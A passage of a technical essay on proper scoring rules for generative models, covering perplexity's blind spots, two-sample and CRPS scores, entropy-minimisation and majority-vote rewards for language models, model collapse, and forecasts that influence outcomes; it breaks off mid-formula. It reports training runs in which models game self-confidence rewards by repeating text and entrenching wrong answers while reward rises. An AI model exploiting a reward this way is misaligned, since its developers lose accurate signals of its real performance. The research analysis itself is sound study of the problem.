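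They also showed that a generator can score well without producing anything readable. Their Periodic-400 repeats a list of the 400 most common tokens, in order of frequency, until the text is 1,024 tokens long. It needs no training and produces the same gibberish every time. The table compares it with real web pages and two trained models. MAUVE, in the last column, compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, and its best value is 1.

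| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |

Presumably the list becomes easy for the scoring model to predict once it starts repeating. On a collection of shorter texts, a 64-token version scored 29.4, better than all the trained diffusion models and much better than the human text, which scored 56.9.

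The middle column is meant to detect such cases. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) explains that researchers began reporting unigram entropy, which measures the variety of tokens within each text, because very repetitive text can have a competitive perplexity. Periodic-400 has the highest unigram entropy of any generator that Franca and Tong tested, since it uses 400 different tokens almost equally often. But the entropy of r, which measures variety between texts, is zero.

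Unigram entropy fails as a safeguard because it too is an average of numbers calculated from one text at a time, and so is linear in r. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proves that a generator with at most two different texts can achieve any optimal trade-off between two such averages. If we plot each possible text as a point, with one score on each axis, a generator's two averages are a weighted average of these points, so they lie in the polygon around them. The best trade-offs lie on the polygon's edges, and every point on an edge is a weighted average of the two corners at its ends. *Open CDLM* (2026) adds that if all the texts have the same length, three are enough to reproduce both averages of any generator exactly, because every point in the polygon lies in a triangle between three of its corners.

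A more intelligent judge would reject Periodic-400, and three of the four language models that Franca and Tong used as judges ranked it below every trained model. But a model's score would still be the average of ratings given to single texts, so the incentive to repeat one excellent text would remain.

Amin and colleagues therefore had a language model judge eight texts at a time, rating each one and sorting them by content. They compared an older generator, MDLM, with a newer one, DiDi-Instruct, whose perplexity was between 1.5 and 4.7 times better. The judge rated the quality of MDLM's texts higher in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the other, and found them more varied in all eight. Each comparison used only 40 texts from each generator, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. DiDi-Instruct's texts often repeated whole passages of sensible sentences.

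However, better perplexity does not always come from lost variety. When Amin and colleagues made MDLM favour probable tokens more strongly, its perplexity at one setting fell from 154.9 to 41.3, and its unigram entropy fell too. But the judge's ratings rose from 4.69 to 5.00 out of 10 for quality and from 8.28 to 8.79 for variety. Generative perplexity improved in both cases, so it couldn't be used to distinguish a better generator from a more repetitive one.

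### What a second sample adds

To reward variety, a score has to compare samples with each other, and two samples are enough. Recall the quadratic score, without its constant:

2r(y) − Σ r(i)².

The evaluator can't read either term from a sample, but both are probabilities of events he can observe. The first contains r(y), the chance that a sample x from r matches the outcome. The other, Σ r(i)², is the chance that two independent samples x and x′ match each other. Write 1[…] for a number that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The payment

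2·1[x = y] − 1[x = x′]

then has the quadratic score as its average over the samples, so it is an unbiased estimate of that score and gives the same incentive for honesty. The term −1[x = x′] is the correction that one-sample payments lack. It charges the forecaster for agreeing with herself, which a deterministic forecaster does every time. With a 0.7 chance of rain, the honest forecaster now averages 0.58, one who reports 0.9 averages 0.50, and one who is certain of rain averages 0.40.

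In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) use the slightly less noisy version 1[x = y] + 1[x′ = y] − 1[x = x′] to evaluate a language model that generates several tokens at a time and has no explicit probabilities. They score runs of one to four tokens and combine the results, because two samples of a long passage would almost never match each other or the real text. To check the measure, they applied it to conventional models whose logarithmic loss they could calculate, and higher scores went with lower loss (correlation −0.966).

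For a yes/no event, this version gives a score of 1 if at least one of the two samples is right and −1 if both are wrong. If it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who is always certain of rain has both samples wrong on 30% of days. One who honestly forecasts a 70% chance has both wrong on only 21%, because her samples sometimes differ, and then one of them must be right.

A forecaster who could choose her samples would exploit this by always submitting one "rain" and one "dry", which would score 1 every day while conveying nothing. The evaluator must therefore draw the samples himself or be sure that they are independent. Ferro notes that no score can make a forecaster prefer a random sample to one she has picked deliberately, and that no fair score exists for some kinds of dependence between samples.

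### Distances instead of matches

Exact matches are useless for temperatures, because two forecasts to many decimal places never agree. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses distances instead. Its loss, in the notation above, is

average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|.

The energy score applies the CRPS formula to several quantities at once, such as the temperatures in many cities, using straight-line distance instead of the absolute difference. The scoringrules documentation page *The theory of proper scoring rules* lists the CRPS, the energy score and the quadratic score as members of one family. Setting the distance between any two different outcomes to 1 turns the formula into ½ minus half the two-sample payment above.

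The subtracted term again makes the score reward honesty rather than certainty. Suppose the temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A forecaster who always names the mean misses by 0.798 degrees on average, while a sample from the true distribution misses by 1.128, so the average error alone favors naming the mean. But two samples from the true distribution also differ by 1.128 degrees on average, and subtracting half of that lowers the loss to 0.564 for a forecaster who gives the true distribution. The loss for always naming the mean stays at 0.798, because the samples are all identical and the subtracted term is zero. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) notes that the CRPS of a single-member ensemble is just the absolute error.

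The standard calculation gets the correction slightly wrong. It treats an ensemble of m members as the whole forecast and averages the distance over all m² pairs, including each member paired with itself. Those m pairs have zero distance, so the calculation understates the spread by a factor of (m − 1)/m and encourages overconfidence. The quadratic score has the same problem when an evaluator treats the fraction of members predicting rain as the reported probability. Ferro calculates that if the true chance of rain is 0.25, a forecaster gets the best expected score by drawing members with a rain probability of 0 for a two-member ensemble, 0.17 for four members and 0.21 for eight. The fair versions of these scores leave out the self-comparisons, which removes the bias for any ensemble of two or more members.

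Weather centres now train forecasting models with this correction. Many early machine-learning models minimised squared error, which made their forecasts more blurred at longer lead times, because a blurred forecast avoids being penalised twice for putting a storm in the wrong place. Lang, Alexe and colleagues trained a model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to minimise a nearly fair CRPS, and its forecasts stayed sharp (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024). The high-resolution version used only two samples per training step. According to *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025), the centre has since put the model into regular service, and NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have adopted the same training approach.

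If every member except one equals the observed value, the exactly fair score doesn't penalize the last member, whatever its value, just as it doesn't penalize one wrong sample in the yes/no case when the other is right. A model that calculates with few decimal places may produce such cases by accident, so Lang and colleagues mixed 95% of the fair score with 5% of the standard one.

### A polynomial limit

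An evaluator can estimate the quadratic score and the CRPS without bias from two samples, but no fixed number of samples is enough for the logarithmic score. *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2023) proves this for finite lists of outcomes. Suppose the evaluator always draws n samples. The probability of any series of samples is the product of n probabilities from the report r, such as r(rain) × r(rain) × r(dry) for n = 3. The expected payment is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the payment for that series, so it is a polynomial in r of degree at most n. Conversely, the evaluator can estimate any such polynomial without bias from n samples.

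For n = 1 the polynomial is linear, so a single sample never gives a strictly proper rule. The quadratic score has degree 2, so it needs two samples from the forecast, along with one real outcome. The logarithm is not a polynomial of any degree, because it falls to minus infinity as r(y) approaches 0, while a polynomial stays finite.

Statisticians can compute a logarithmic score from samples by estimating a smooth density and taking its logarithm at the outcome. But Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, warn that the score can depend heavily on the amount of smoothing when few samples lie near the outcome.

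Kimpara and colleagues show that the restriction disappears if the number of samples is random and has no upper limit. A simple scheme illustrates why. The evaluator keeps drawing from r until a sample matches the outcome y. If the first sample matches, he charges nothing. Otherwise he charges 1 for the first miss, ½ for the next, ⅓ for the one after that, and so on. The chance that the first k samples all miss is (1 − r(y))^k, so the expected charge is

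(1 − r(y)) + (1 − r(y))²/2 + (1 − r(y))³/3 + … = −log r(y).

This is the logarithmic loss. If a forecaster gave rain a probability of 0.7, her average loss when it rains is 0.3 + 0.045 + 0.009 + … = 0.357. If she gave the outcome a probability of 0, the drawing never stops and the loss grows without limit.

Kimpara and colleagues' scheme uses the same series but always stops. The evaluator draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, with mean α. If h of the samples differ from y, then h(h − 1)…(h − k + 1)/α^k averages exactly (1 − r(y))^k, so the evaluator can add up the series term by term. The terms are zero once k exceeds h, so each penalty is finite.

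The method is unbiased, but it can require a very large number of samples. Under the simple scheme, an outcome with a reported probability of one in a million takes a million draws on average, and whole paragraphs of text are far less probable. In tests with 10,000 possible outcomes, Kimpara and colleagues needed on the order of 100,000 samples before their average estimates came within about 10% of the true values.

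### Scheduled sampling

A model's samples can also serve as context for later predictions during training. A sequence model is ordinarily trained to predict each word from the real words before it, but when it generates text, it continues from its own words, so small errors can accumulate. To address this, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling in 2015. During training, they replaced a growing share of the real earlier words with samples from the model. They still scored the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real next word. The method contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition.

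Huszár proved that its objective is improper, using sequences of only two symbols. Let q₁ and q₂ be the true distributions of the first and second symbols taken separately, and let q(·|z) be the distribution of the second symbol when the first is z. Use the same notation for the model r. With real context, the expected logarithmic score falls short of its maximum by

KL(q₁‖r₁) + Σ q₁(z) KL(q(·|z) ‖ r(·|z)).

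This is zero only if the model predicts the first symbol correctly and predicts the second correctly after every first symbol that can occur.

Now replace the first symbol with a sample z from the model. The real second symbol followed the real first symbol, which the model no longer sees. Since z was drawn independently, it carries no information about the second symbol, whose distribution is q₂ whatever z happens to be. Leaving out a constant, the shortfall becomes

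KL(q₁‖r₁) + Σ r₁(z) KL(q₂ ‖ r(·|z)).

This is zero when r₁ = q₁ and r(·|z) = q₂ for every z the model can produce. The best model therefore matches each symbol's overall frequency but leaves out the dependence between the symbols.

For example, suppose that half of the training texts are "Hong Kong" and half are "New York". With real context, the model learns that "Kong" always follows "Hong". With sampled context, the word after "Hong" is "York" half the time, so a model that follows the correct rule has an expected score of minus infinity for the second word. A model that gives each word probability ½ scores better, at −0.693, but writes "Hong York" a quarter of the time. If training replaces the first word with a sampled one in half of the cases, the best model follows "Hong" with "Kong" only 75% of the time.

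The logarithmic score works properly here because it rewards the correct probabilities for the second word given a meaningless first word. It doesn't push the model towards certainty, as scoring by log q(x) does when x is drawn from q. The problem is that the method pairs a sampled first word with a second word that followed a different one. Huszár suggested that the method may have succeeded in the competition because its users stopped training before the model reached this optimum.

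## Language models trained on their own answers

Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text and grade its predictions with the logarithmic score. The predictions do not change the text, so the score is proper here, and the model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in human writing.

In 2025 several research groups applied the logarithmic score to text that a language model had written itself. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a formula gives each answer a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. The reward usually depends on whether the answer matches a known solution or, for a program, passes tests. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded each answer with the log-probability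 that the model had given it, a method they call EM-RL (EM stands for entropy minimisation). Because the model is scored on answers it generated, the average reward is minus the entropy of its answers, and a model that always gives the same answer to a question gets the highest average reward.

### Where the gradient comes from

Researchers in this field write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to a complete answer y, so π takes the place of the report r. Training changes the numerical parameters inside the model, and ∇ stands for the list of rates of change as each parameter varies. By the product rule, the average reward changes at the rate

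∇ Σ π(y) log π(y) = Σ log π(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇log π(y).

The sum containing ∇π(y) is the effect of changing which answers the model samples. The sum containing ∇log π(y) is the effect of changing the reward for answers it has already sampled, and this is zero, because π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) and the probabilities always add up to 1:

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The whole gradient, −∇H(π), therefore comes from the sampling. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives this for models that write one token at a time. Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number and includes only the effect on sampling, so when the reward is the log-probability, its average gradient is exactly −∇H(π).

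Suppose the model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a question's three possible answers, A, B and C. The entropy H(π) is 1.030. If the model computes these probabilities from one raw score per answer, as neural networks usually do, the gradient for the raw score of answer y is π(y)[log π(y) + H(π)], which is 0.168 for A, −0.052 for B and −0.116 for C. An answer gains if its log-probability is above the average, so the most probable answer always gains, whether or not it is correct.

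Some methods reward low entropy token by token. Agarwal and colleagues tested a second version of EM-RL whose reward is minus the sum of the next-token entropies along the sampled answer. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced RENT, which uses the average instead. Huang and colleagues prove that the sum is an unbiased estimate of the entropy of complete answers if this entropy is finite. But the next-token entropies change with the model's parameters, and an algorithm that treats them as fixed rewards misses the part of the gradient that comes from this change.

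EM-FT, a third method of Agarwal and colleagues, instead directly lowers the entropy at each step of a sampled text and ignores how this changes which texts the model samples. Suppose an answer begins with "yes" or "no", each with probability ½. After "yes" the rest is certain, and after "no" there are two equally probable continuations. EM-FT has no effect here, because both choices are at even odds, where a small change in probability leaves the entropy the same to a first approximation. The exact gradient moves the model towards "yes", since the complete answer beginning with "yes" has probability ½ and the other two have ¼ each. Huang and colleagues used both parts of the gradient to adapt Whisper, a speech recognition model, to one recording at a time, resetting it after each. Its transcriptions improved across more than 20 kinds of speech and background noise.

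### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. If π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning, they subtract β times KL(π‖π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a log-probability reward the total is

−H(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) = (1 − β) Σ π(y) log π(y) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The KL divergence includes the negative entropy of π, so the penalty cancels a fraction β of the reward for certainty. If β is below 1, the remaining objective is still strictly convex in π, so only a deterministic model can be optimal. A model that always answers y scores β log π_ref(y), so the best model always gives the answer that was most probable under the starting model. At β = 1 only the linear part of the objective is left, and always giving that answer is still optimal. The objective is then the payment log q(x)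 for a single sample, with the starting model in place of the truth.

If β is above 1, the total is, apart from a constant, −(β − 1) times the KL divergence from π to a distribution proportional to a power of π_ref. The best model is therefore

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β − 1)).

The table applies this to the three answers.

| β | Exponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
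| 1.1 | 11 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.781 | 0.169 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.517 | 0.295 | 0.189 |

The exponent is always above 1, so even a strong penalty leaves the model more certain than it was. Agarwal and colleagues set β to 0.001. Staying at the starting probabilities then earns −1.030, certainty about A earns −0.0007, and certainty about C earns −0.0016, so the score is nearly the same for certainty about the most likely answer as for certainty about the least likely one. Under the exact gradient, the model becomes certain of A because A starts with the highest probability. But a run of unusual samples could make it certain of another answer, and the penalty would not return it to A.

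Training in rounds gives the same threshold. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives the best model when the rewards stay frozen at their current values. For the log-probability reward, each round multiplies π_ref by the current π raised to the power 1/β. Starting from π_ref, the exponent on π_ref goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2 if β = 2, but goes 1, 3, 7, 15 and grows without limit if β = 0.5.

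Values of β from different experiments are hard to compare. If all answers have L tokens and the reward is the average log-probability per token, the threshold falls from 1 to 1/L. GRPO, a common training algorithm, also divides the rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which changes the balance again.

### Why certainty can improve the answers

A mathematics question usually has one right answer, and a model's most probable answer is right more often than a random sample from the model. Suppose a model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers on each of 100 questions, and the most probable answer is right on 70 of them and the second most probable on the other 30. Sampling gets 44 questions right on average, and always giving the most probable answer gets 70. But sharpening the model so that it always gives that answer makes it a much worse forecaster. Its average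 logarithmic score on the right answers falls from −0.846 to minus infinity, because it gives probability 0 to the right answer on 30 questions.

Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed the idea in 2004, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, for classifiers with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They trained a classifier to score well on the labelled examples and to make low-entropy predictions on the rest. This helps if the classes form separate clusters, because the boundary between classes, where predictions are uncertain, should then run through regions with few examples. The labelled examples showed which class each cluster represented. Later work on image classifiers dropped them and minimised entropy alone, on new images that differed from the training set. Ma et al. (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, found that the classical method can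 distort how often a classifier predicts each class, and they added a correction.

In early work on language models, Agarwal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one on 35,000 mathematics questions and the other on 25,000 programming questions. The table gives average scores, in percent, on five mathematics tests and two programming tests.

| Training | Known answers used | Mathematics | Programming |
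|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| RLOO | yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| GRPO | yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| EM-RL, log-probability | no | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL, token entropy | no | 42.9 | 27.0 |

EM-RL nearly matched RLOO and GRPO, which are ordinary reinforcement learning methods, without using the checked answers they rely on. But Agarwal and colleagues stopped each run early based on a validation set, so these figures don't show what further training would have done. The gains on mathematics were smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from another model family and was weaker at the subject. Minimising entropy brought no improvement on a test of predicting an individual's values, where confidence is a poor guide to correctness.

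Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT on six models. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on 500 competition problems and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a harder contest. On every benchmark except GSM8K, they trained each model on the test questions, without the answers. On GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems with separate training and test sets, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 38.1% to 49.2%. The other five models gained between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points, and three of them did slightly better with a reward that only checked the format of the answer.

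Format explains some of the other gains too. Prabhudesai and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewards of 0 or 1 at random. Its average over the five benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.8%, the same rise as with the format reward, while RENT raised it to 57.7%. Rewarding confidence therefore produced a larger gain than format can explain, at least on questions the model had practised.

These models may also have seen the test questions during pretraining, in which case sharpening might only bring out memorised answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* addresses this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text stripped of such questions. About ten updates on a single unlabelled example still improved its mathematics, logic and programming. Such a short run could hardly have taught the model new mathematics, which suggests that the updates made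 it more reliable at using abilities it already had.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Much of the evidence on longer training comes from majority voting, a different reward that doesn't use log-probabilities. The model answers a question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. With enough votes, this is the zero-one score applied to an outcome the model generated itself, and its average is the probability of the most common answer. That average is also highest for a model that always gives the same answer.

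The two rewards can favour different answers. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through six different wordings of the solution, each with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer through a single solution with probability 0.4. The right answer wins the vote by 0.6 to 0.4. The log-probability reward is higher for the wrong solution, because it is computed on the complete text and each correct text has a probability of only 0.1.

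A penalty also affects the two rewards differently. If it measures change from a fixed starting model, the optimum under the majority reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.5 reaches 0.731, whereas a log-probability reward with the same β leads to certainty. He et al. prove that majority voting still converges to certainty if the penalty applies only to the change in each round. The odds then grow by the same factor every round, and 0.5 becomes 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953. The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same. It did in a check on four single problems, with 1,024 answers sampled per step, and its share rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% in 50 steps.

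### Longer training

He and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how long the gains last. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. They tested it on three sets of contest problems. Early on, training with majority votes matched or beat training with the true answers. Later, the reward based on majority votes kept rising while test accuracy fell, and the rewards agreed less and less with the true answers.

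He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of answers per question, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of problems in each update for five different rewards. Nearly every setting ended in decline. Majority voting collapsed within 20 steps when they updated the model on one problem at a time. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 votes per question and within 220 with 16, but lasted for one pass through the 17,000 problems with eight or fewer. More votes identify the majority answer more reliably but also push the model towards it harder. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by about 40 steps. When they combined the most stable settings for majority voting, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the problems.

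The five rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the plain probability of an answer, which is the linear score, made answers too short, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Five tokens with probability 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.33, and twenty such tokens have 0.01. Averaging the log-probability or the entropy over tokens removes the advantage of short answers but favors repetition. If a twenty-token answer continues with 100 repeated tokens that the model predicts with probability 0.99, its average log-probability improves from −0.223 to −0.046. Models trained on either average filled their answers with repetition, which also scores well on generative perplexity.

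Majority voting declined more slowly, because padding an answer does not get it more votes. Self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform, also declined more slowly.

He et al. call the eventual collapse inevitable, but their results are a little more mixed. Self-certainty stayed stable in several settings but brought little improvement, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on a stronger model's worked solutions kept its rewards more than 80% accurate for the whole run. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Larger models in the same family tended to collapse sooner. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so these step counts are weak evidence about the much larger systems that the leading laboratories train.

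### What the model learns from one problem

He and colleagues tested whether training corrected mistakes or only entrenched them. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability as the reward. Each run lasted 100 rounds, with eight sampled answers per round. They then checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In 22 of the 25 runs, that answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. The answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

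The exceptions are consistent with the gradient. In the two runs that ended well, the highest-reward sample was usually correct from early on, even though the token-by-token answer was not. In the run that went wrong, the highest-reward sample alternated between correct and incorrect.

Training on one problem can still help with another. He et al. picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained on each alone. The model became more confident in its wrong answers to those problems but began to solve two problems outside the six. The same two had gone from wrong to right in the single-problem runs, so their answers were probably easy to change. Majority voting on the 30 AIME problems provides stronger evidence. If training only made each problem's majority answer certain, accuracy could not exceed that of the starting model's majority vote, which was 50.8%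 with 1,024 votes for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After training, the model averaged 68.1% on single answers, so training on some of the problems must have changed the majority answer on others.

### Small sets of questions

The size of the training set also affects whether a model collapses. He and colleagues gave the model 600 updates on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, again with majority voting. Accuracy remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more it fell while the reward rose. When they repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

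The model became nearly certain of its answers on the 32 problems, as the theory predicts, but this did no damage elsewhere. He and colleagues suggest that it learned the answers to a few particular questions without changing its general habits. The KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. In a harsher test, they chose 32 problems on which nearly every majority answer was wrong. The model converged on the wrong answers, yet its scores on two other sets of problems improved.

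Adapting a model to a small set of questions just before it answers them is therefore safer than using its confidence to train it more generally. He et al. also propose using the time a model takes to collapse to measure how well its confidence tracks correctness. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary training with known answers. He et al. say the measure needs no labels, but they define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, and checking accuracy requires the true answers.

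### Attempts to correct the reward

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) measures entropy over the meanings of answers, so that different wordings of the same answer count together. It excludes questions from training when this entropy is very high, because the most common answer is then unreliable, or very low, because more training would only add overconfidence. The paper warns that a model can still earn the reward by becoming certain of a common wrong answer.

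Open-ended writing has no single right answer for the model to become certain of. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, trained a model on good writing and then used its log-probabilities as a reward. Scores from automated judges mostly rose, but the writing became more uniform and formulaic. Their correction adds a bonus for tokens that training on good writing made more probable, and shrinks the bonus for tokens that are already very probable. On one test of long-form writing, the score went from 83.1 before reinforcement learning to 84.5 with the plain reward and 86.3 with the corrected one. For another model, the plain reward lowered the score for literature and arts from 70.6 to 69.6, while the corrected reward raised it to 74.2.

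The correction slows the loss of variety but doesn't remove its cause. As long as the models that compute the reward stay fixed, each sample is rewarded on its own, so always choosing the same token is still among the best policies, though the correction may favor a more interesting token. The KL penalty in their training can preserve some variety, because with a fixed reward, any positive penalty weight β keeps the policy from becoming completely certain.

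A reward can also depend on a check whose result is not determined by the model's confidence. He and colleagues used arithmetic puzzles in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to verify. The model wrote a solution and then checked it when given a separate prompt. The accuracy of these checks dipped at around step 200, as the model found wrong solutions that passed them, and then recovered. Results were much better than with the log-probability reward, but the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that a reward is more exposed to miscalibration and exploitation the less it depends on independent evidence.

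### Samples treated as ordinary data

Suppose developers instead save a model's answers and train on them as if people had written them. The samples now stay fixed while the model changes, so only the sum Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) remains in the gradient, and that sum is zero. The score is proper again, and because the samples come from the current model, that model is already the best forecast of them. Training therefore does not change the model on average.

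Any actual set of samples differs from the average, however, and repeated training accumulates the differences. Take a model that gives rain a probability r. Draw n samples, replace r with the fraction r′ that are rain, and repeat. The expected value of r′ is r, and its variance is r(1 − r)/n, so

E[r′(1 − r′)] = r − r² − r(1 − r)/n = (1 − 1/n) r(1 − r).

The quantity r(1 − r) is half the chance that two independent draws differ. Its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/n in every round, and eventually only one outcome remains. With n = 10 and r starting at 0.7, this expected value falls from 0.210 to 0.189 after one round, 0.073 after ten and 0.002 after 44. The same process describes genes in a small population, and a standard approximation from population genetics gives an average time to certainty of 2n times the starting entropy, or about 12 rounds here.

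The value of r drifts at random, but its expected value never changes, so a model that starts at 0.7 ends up certain of rain with probability 0.7 and certain of dry weather with probability 0.3. Under the exact gradient of a log-probability reward, the same model always ends up certain of rain. Rare outcomes usually disappear first. An outcome with probability 0.05 is missing from 60% of samples of size ten, and once it is missing it cannot return.

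Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on encyclopedia text, had it generate a replacement training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process for several generations. Later models performed worse on the original text and sometimes produced repetitive nonsense. When each generation was also trained on a random tenth of the original data, the decline was minor. Their models also made errors in fitting the data, in addition to the sampling noise that the simple calculation includes.

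A little real data helps a lot. If each of the ten samples comes from the real weather with probability 0.1 and from the model otherwise, the expected value of r(1 − r) settles at about 63% of its true value instead of falling to zero, because real samples keep reintroducing outcomes that the model has stopped producing.

Keeping all the old data works even without new observations. If the developers add ten samples to the pool each round and refit to everything collected so far, the k-th batch is only a 1/k share of the pool, and the expected value of r(1 − r) shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/(10k²). These factors approach 1 so quickly that about 94% of the starting value remains however long the process runs. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the error in linear regression grew steadily when each generation's data replaced the last, but stayed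 below a fixed limit when the data accumulated. Experiments with language and image models gave similar results. However, Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Selecting among the model's samples again pushes its forecast toward the more probable answer, instead of letting it drift. If developers draw two samples at a time and keep the one to which the model assigns the higher probability, rain makes up 91% of the data when r = 0.7, and more than 99% after another round. The training step still treats the samples as ordinary data, but the selection rule now rewards the model's confidence.

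## Methods for restoring the incentive to forecast honestly

The expected score of a forecaster who influences the outcome is

S(r, f(r)) = G(f(r)) − D(r).

Here G(f(r)) is higher when the outcome is more predictable, and D(r), which is the KL divergence under the logarithmic score, is the score she loses when her report differs from the distribution f(r) that follows it. Some proposed repairs penalize errors so heavily that D(r) outweighs G(f(r)), some cancel G(f(r)), and others score her on outcomes that her report cannot change.

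### Steeper scoring rules

For a yes/no event, the limit on the error in the best report depends on the ratio |g/g′|, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential rule can make this ratio as small as the designer likes. If g(r) = e^(kr), then g′ is k times g, and the ratio is 1/k at every report. The tangent formula turns this g into a scoring rule that pays

- e^(kr) × (1/k + 1 − r) if the event happens;
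- e^(kr) × (1/k − r) if it does not.

For the event whose only correct forecast is 0.7, with α = 0.5, a forecaster scored by the exponential rule with k = 50 reports 0.72, and the event then has a chance of 0.71. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster reports 0.899 and the chance is 0.799.

A drawback of this rule is that the penalty for a mistake depends heavily on the true chance, q. A mistake of a given size lowers the forecaster's expected score by a constant times e^(kq), so with k = 50 the same mistake loses about 4,160 times as much at q = ⅔ as at q = ½. A human expert would need extremely large payments when q is high or would get almost nothing when q is low. An AI model trained on such a rule might predict much less well where the penalty is small.

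Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a small enough permitted error has this fault, even if we consider only probabilities between ¼ and ¾. The ratio between the highest and lowest stakes must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For α = 0.5, their formula gives no useful lower bound on the ratio when the permitted error is 0.01, but when the error is 0.001, the ratio must be at least 650 million.

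Under a steep rule, the forecaster also prefers some correct forecasts to others. In the bank-run example, where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct, the rule with k = 50 leads the newspaper to report about 0.927, which makes the chance of a run about 0.916. If the designer writes the same rule for the chance of no run, the newspaper reports a chance of a run slightly below 0.1. A designer who knew about both possibilities could choose the safer version, but one who didn't might choose the riskier one without knowing it.

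The method fails with three outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can push the error below a certain limit for every f, and that this limit is proportional to α when α is small. The possible reports can be drawn as a triangle, with G as the height of a landscape above it. When the forecaster moves her report along a contour line, her influence may still push the outcome uphill, and the more gently the contour bends, the further she can go before her errors outweigh the gain. Keeping errors small everywhere would require every contour to bend as tightly as a tiny circle, which is impossible for contours that cross the triangle.

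### Audits

An employer could instead investigate the forecaster and fine her for misreporting. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this with an expected fine that grows with the distance between the report r and the original chance p. If the fine is (κ/2)(r − p)² and a fraction α of any departure from p passes through to the event, the best report under the quadratic score (counting one of the two squares) is

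p + α(2p − 1) / (κ + 2 − 4α),

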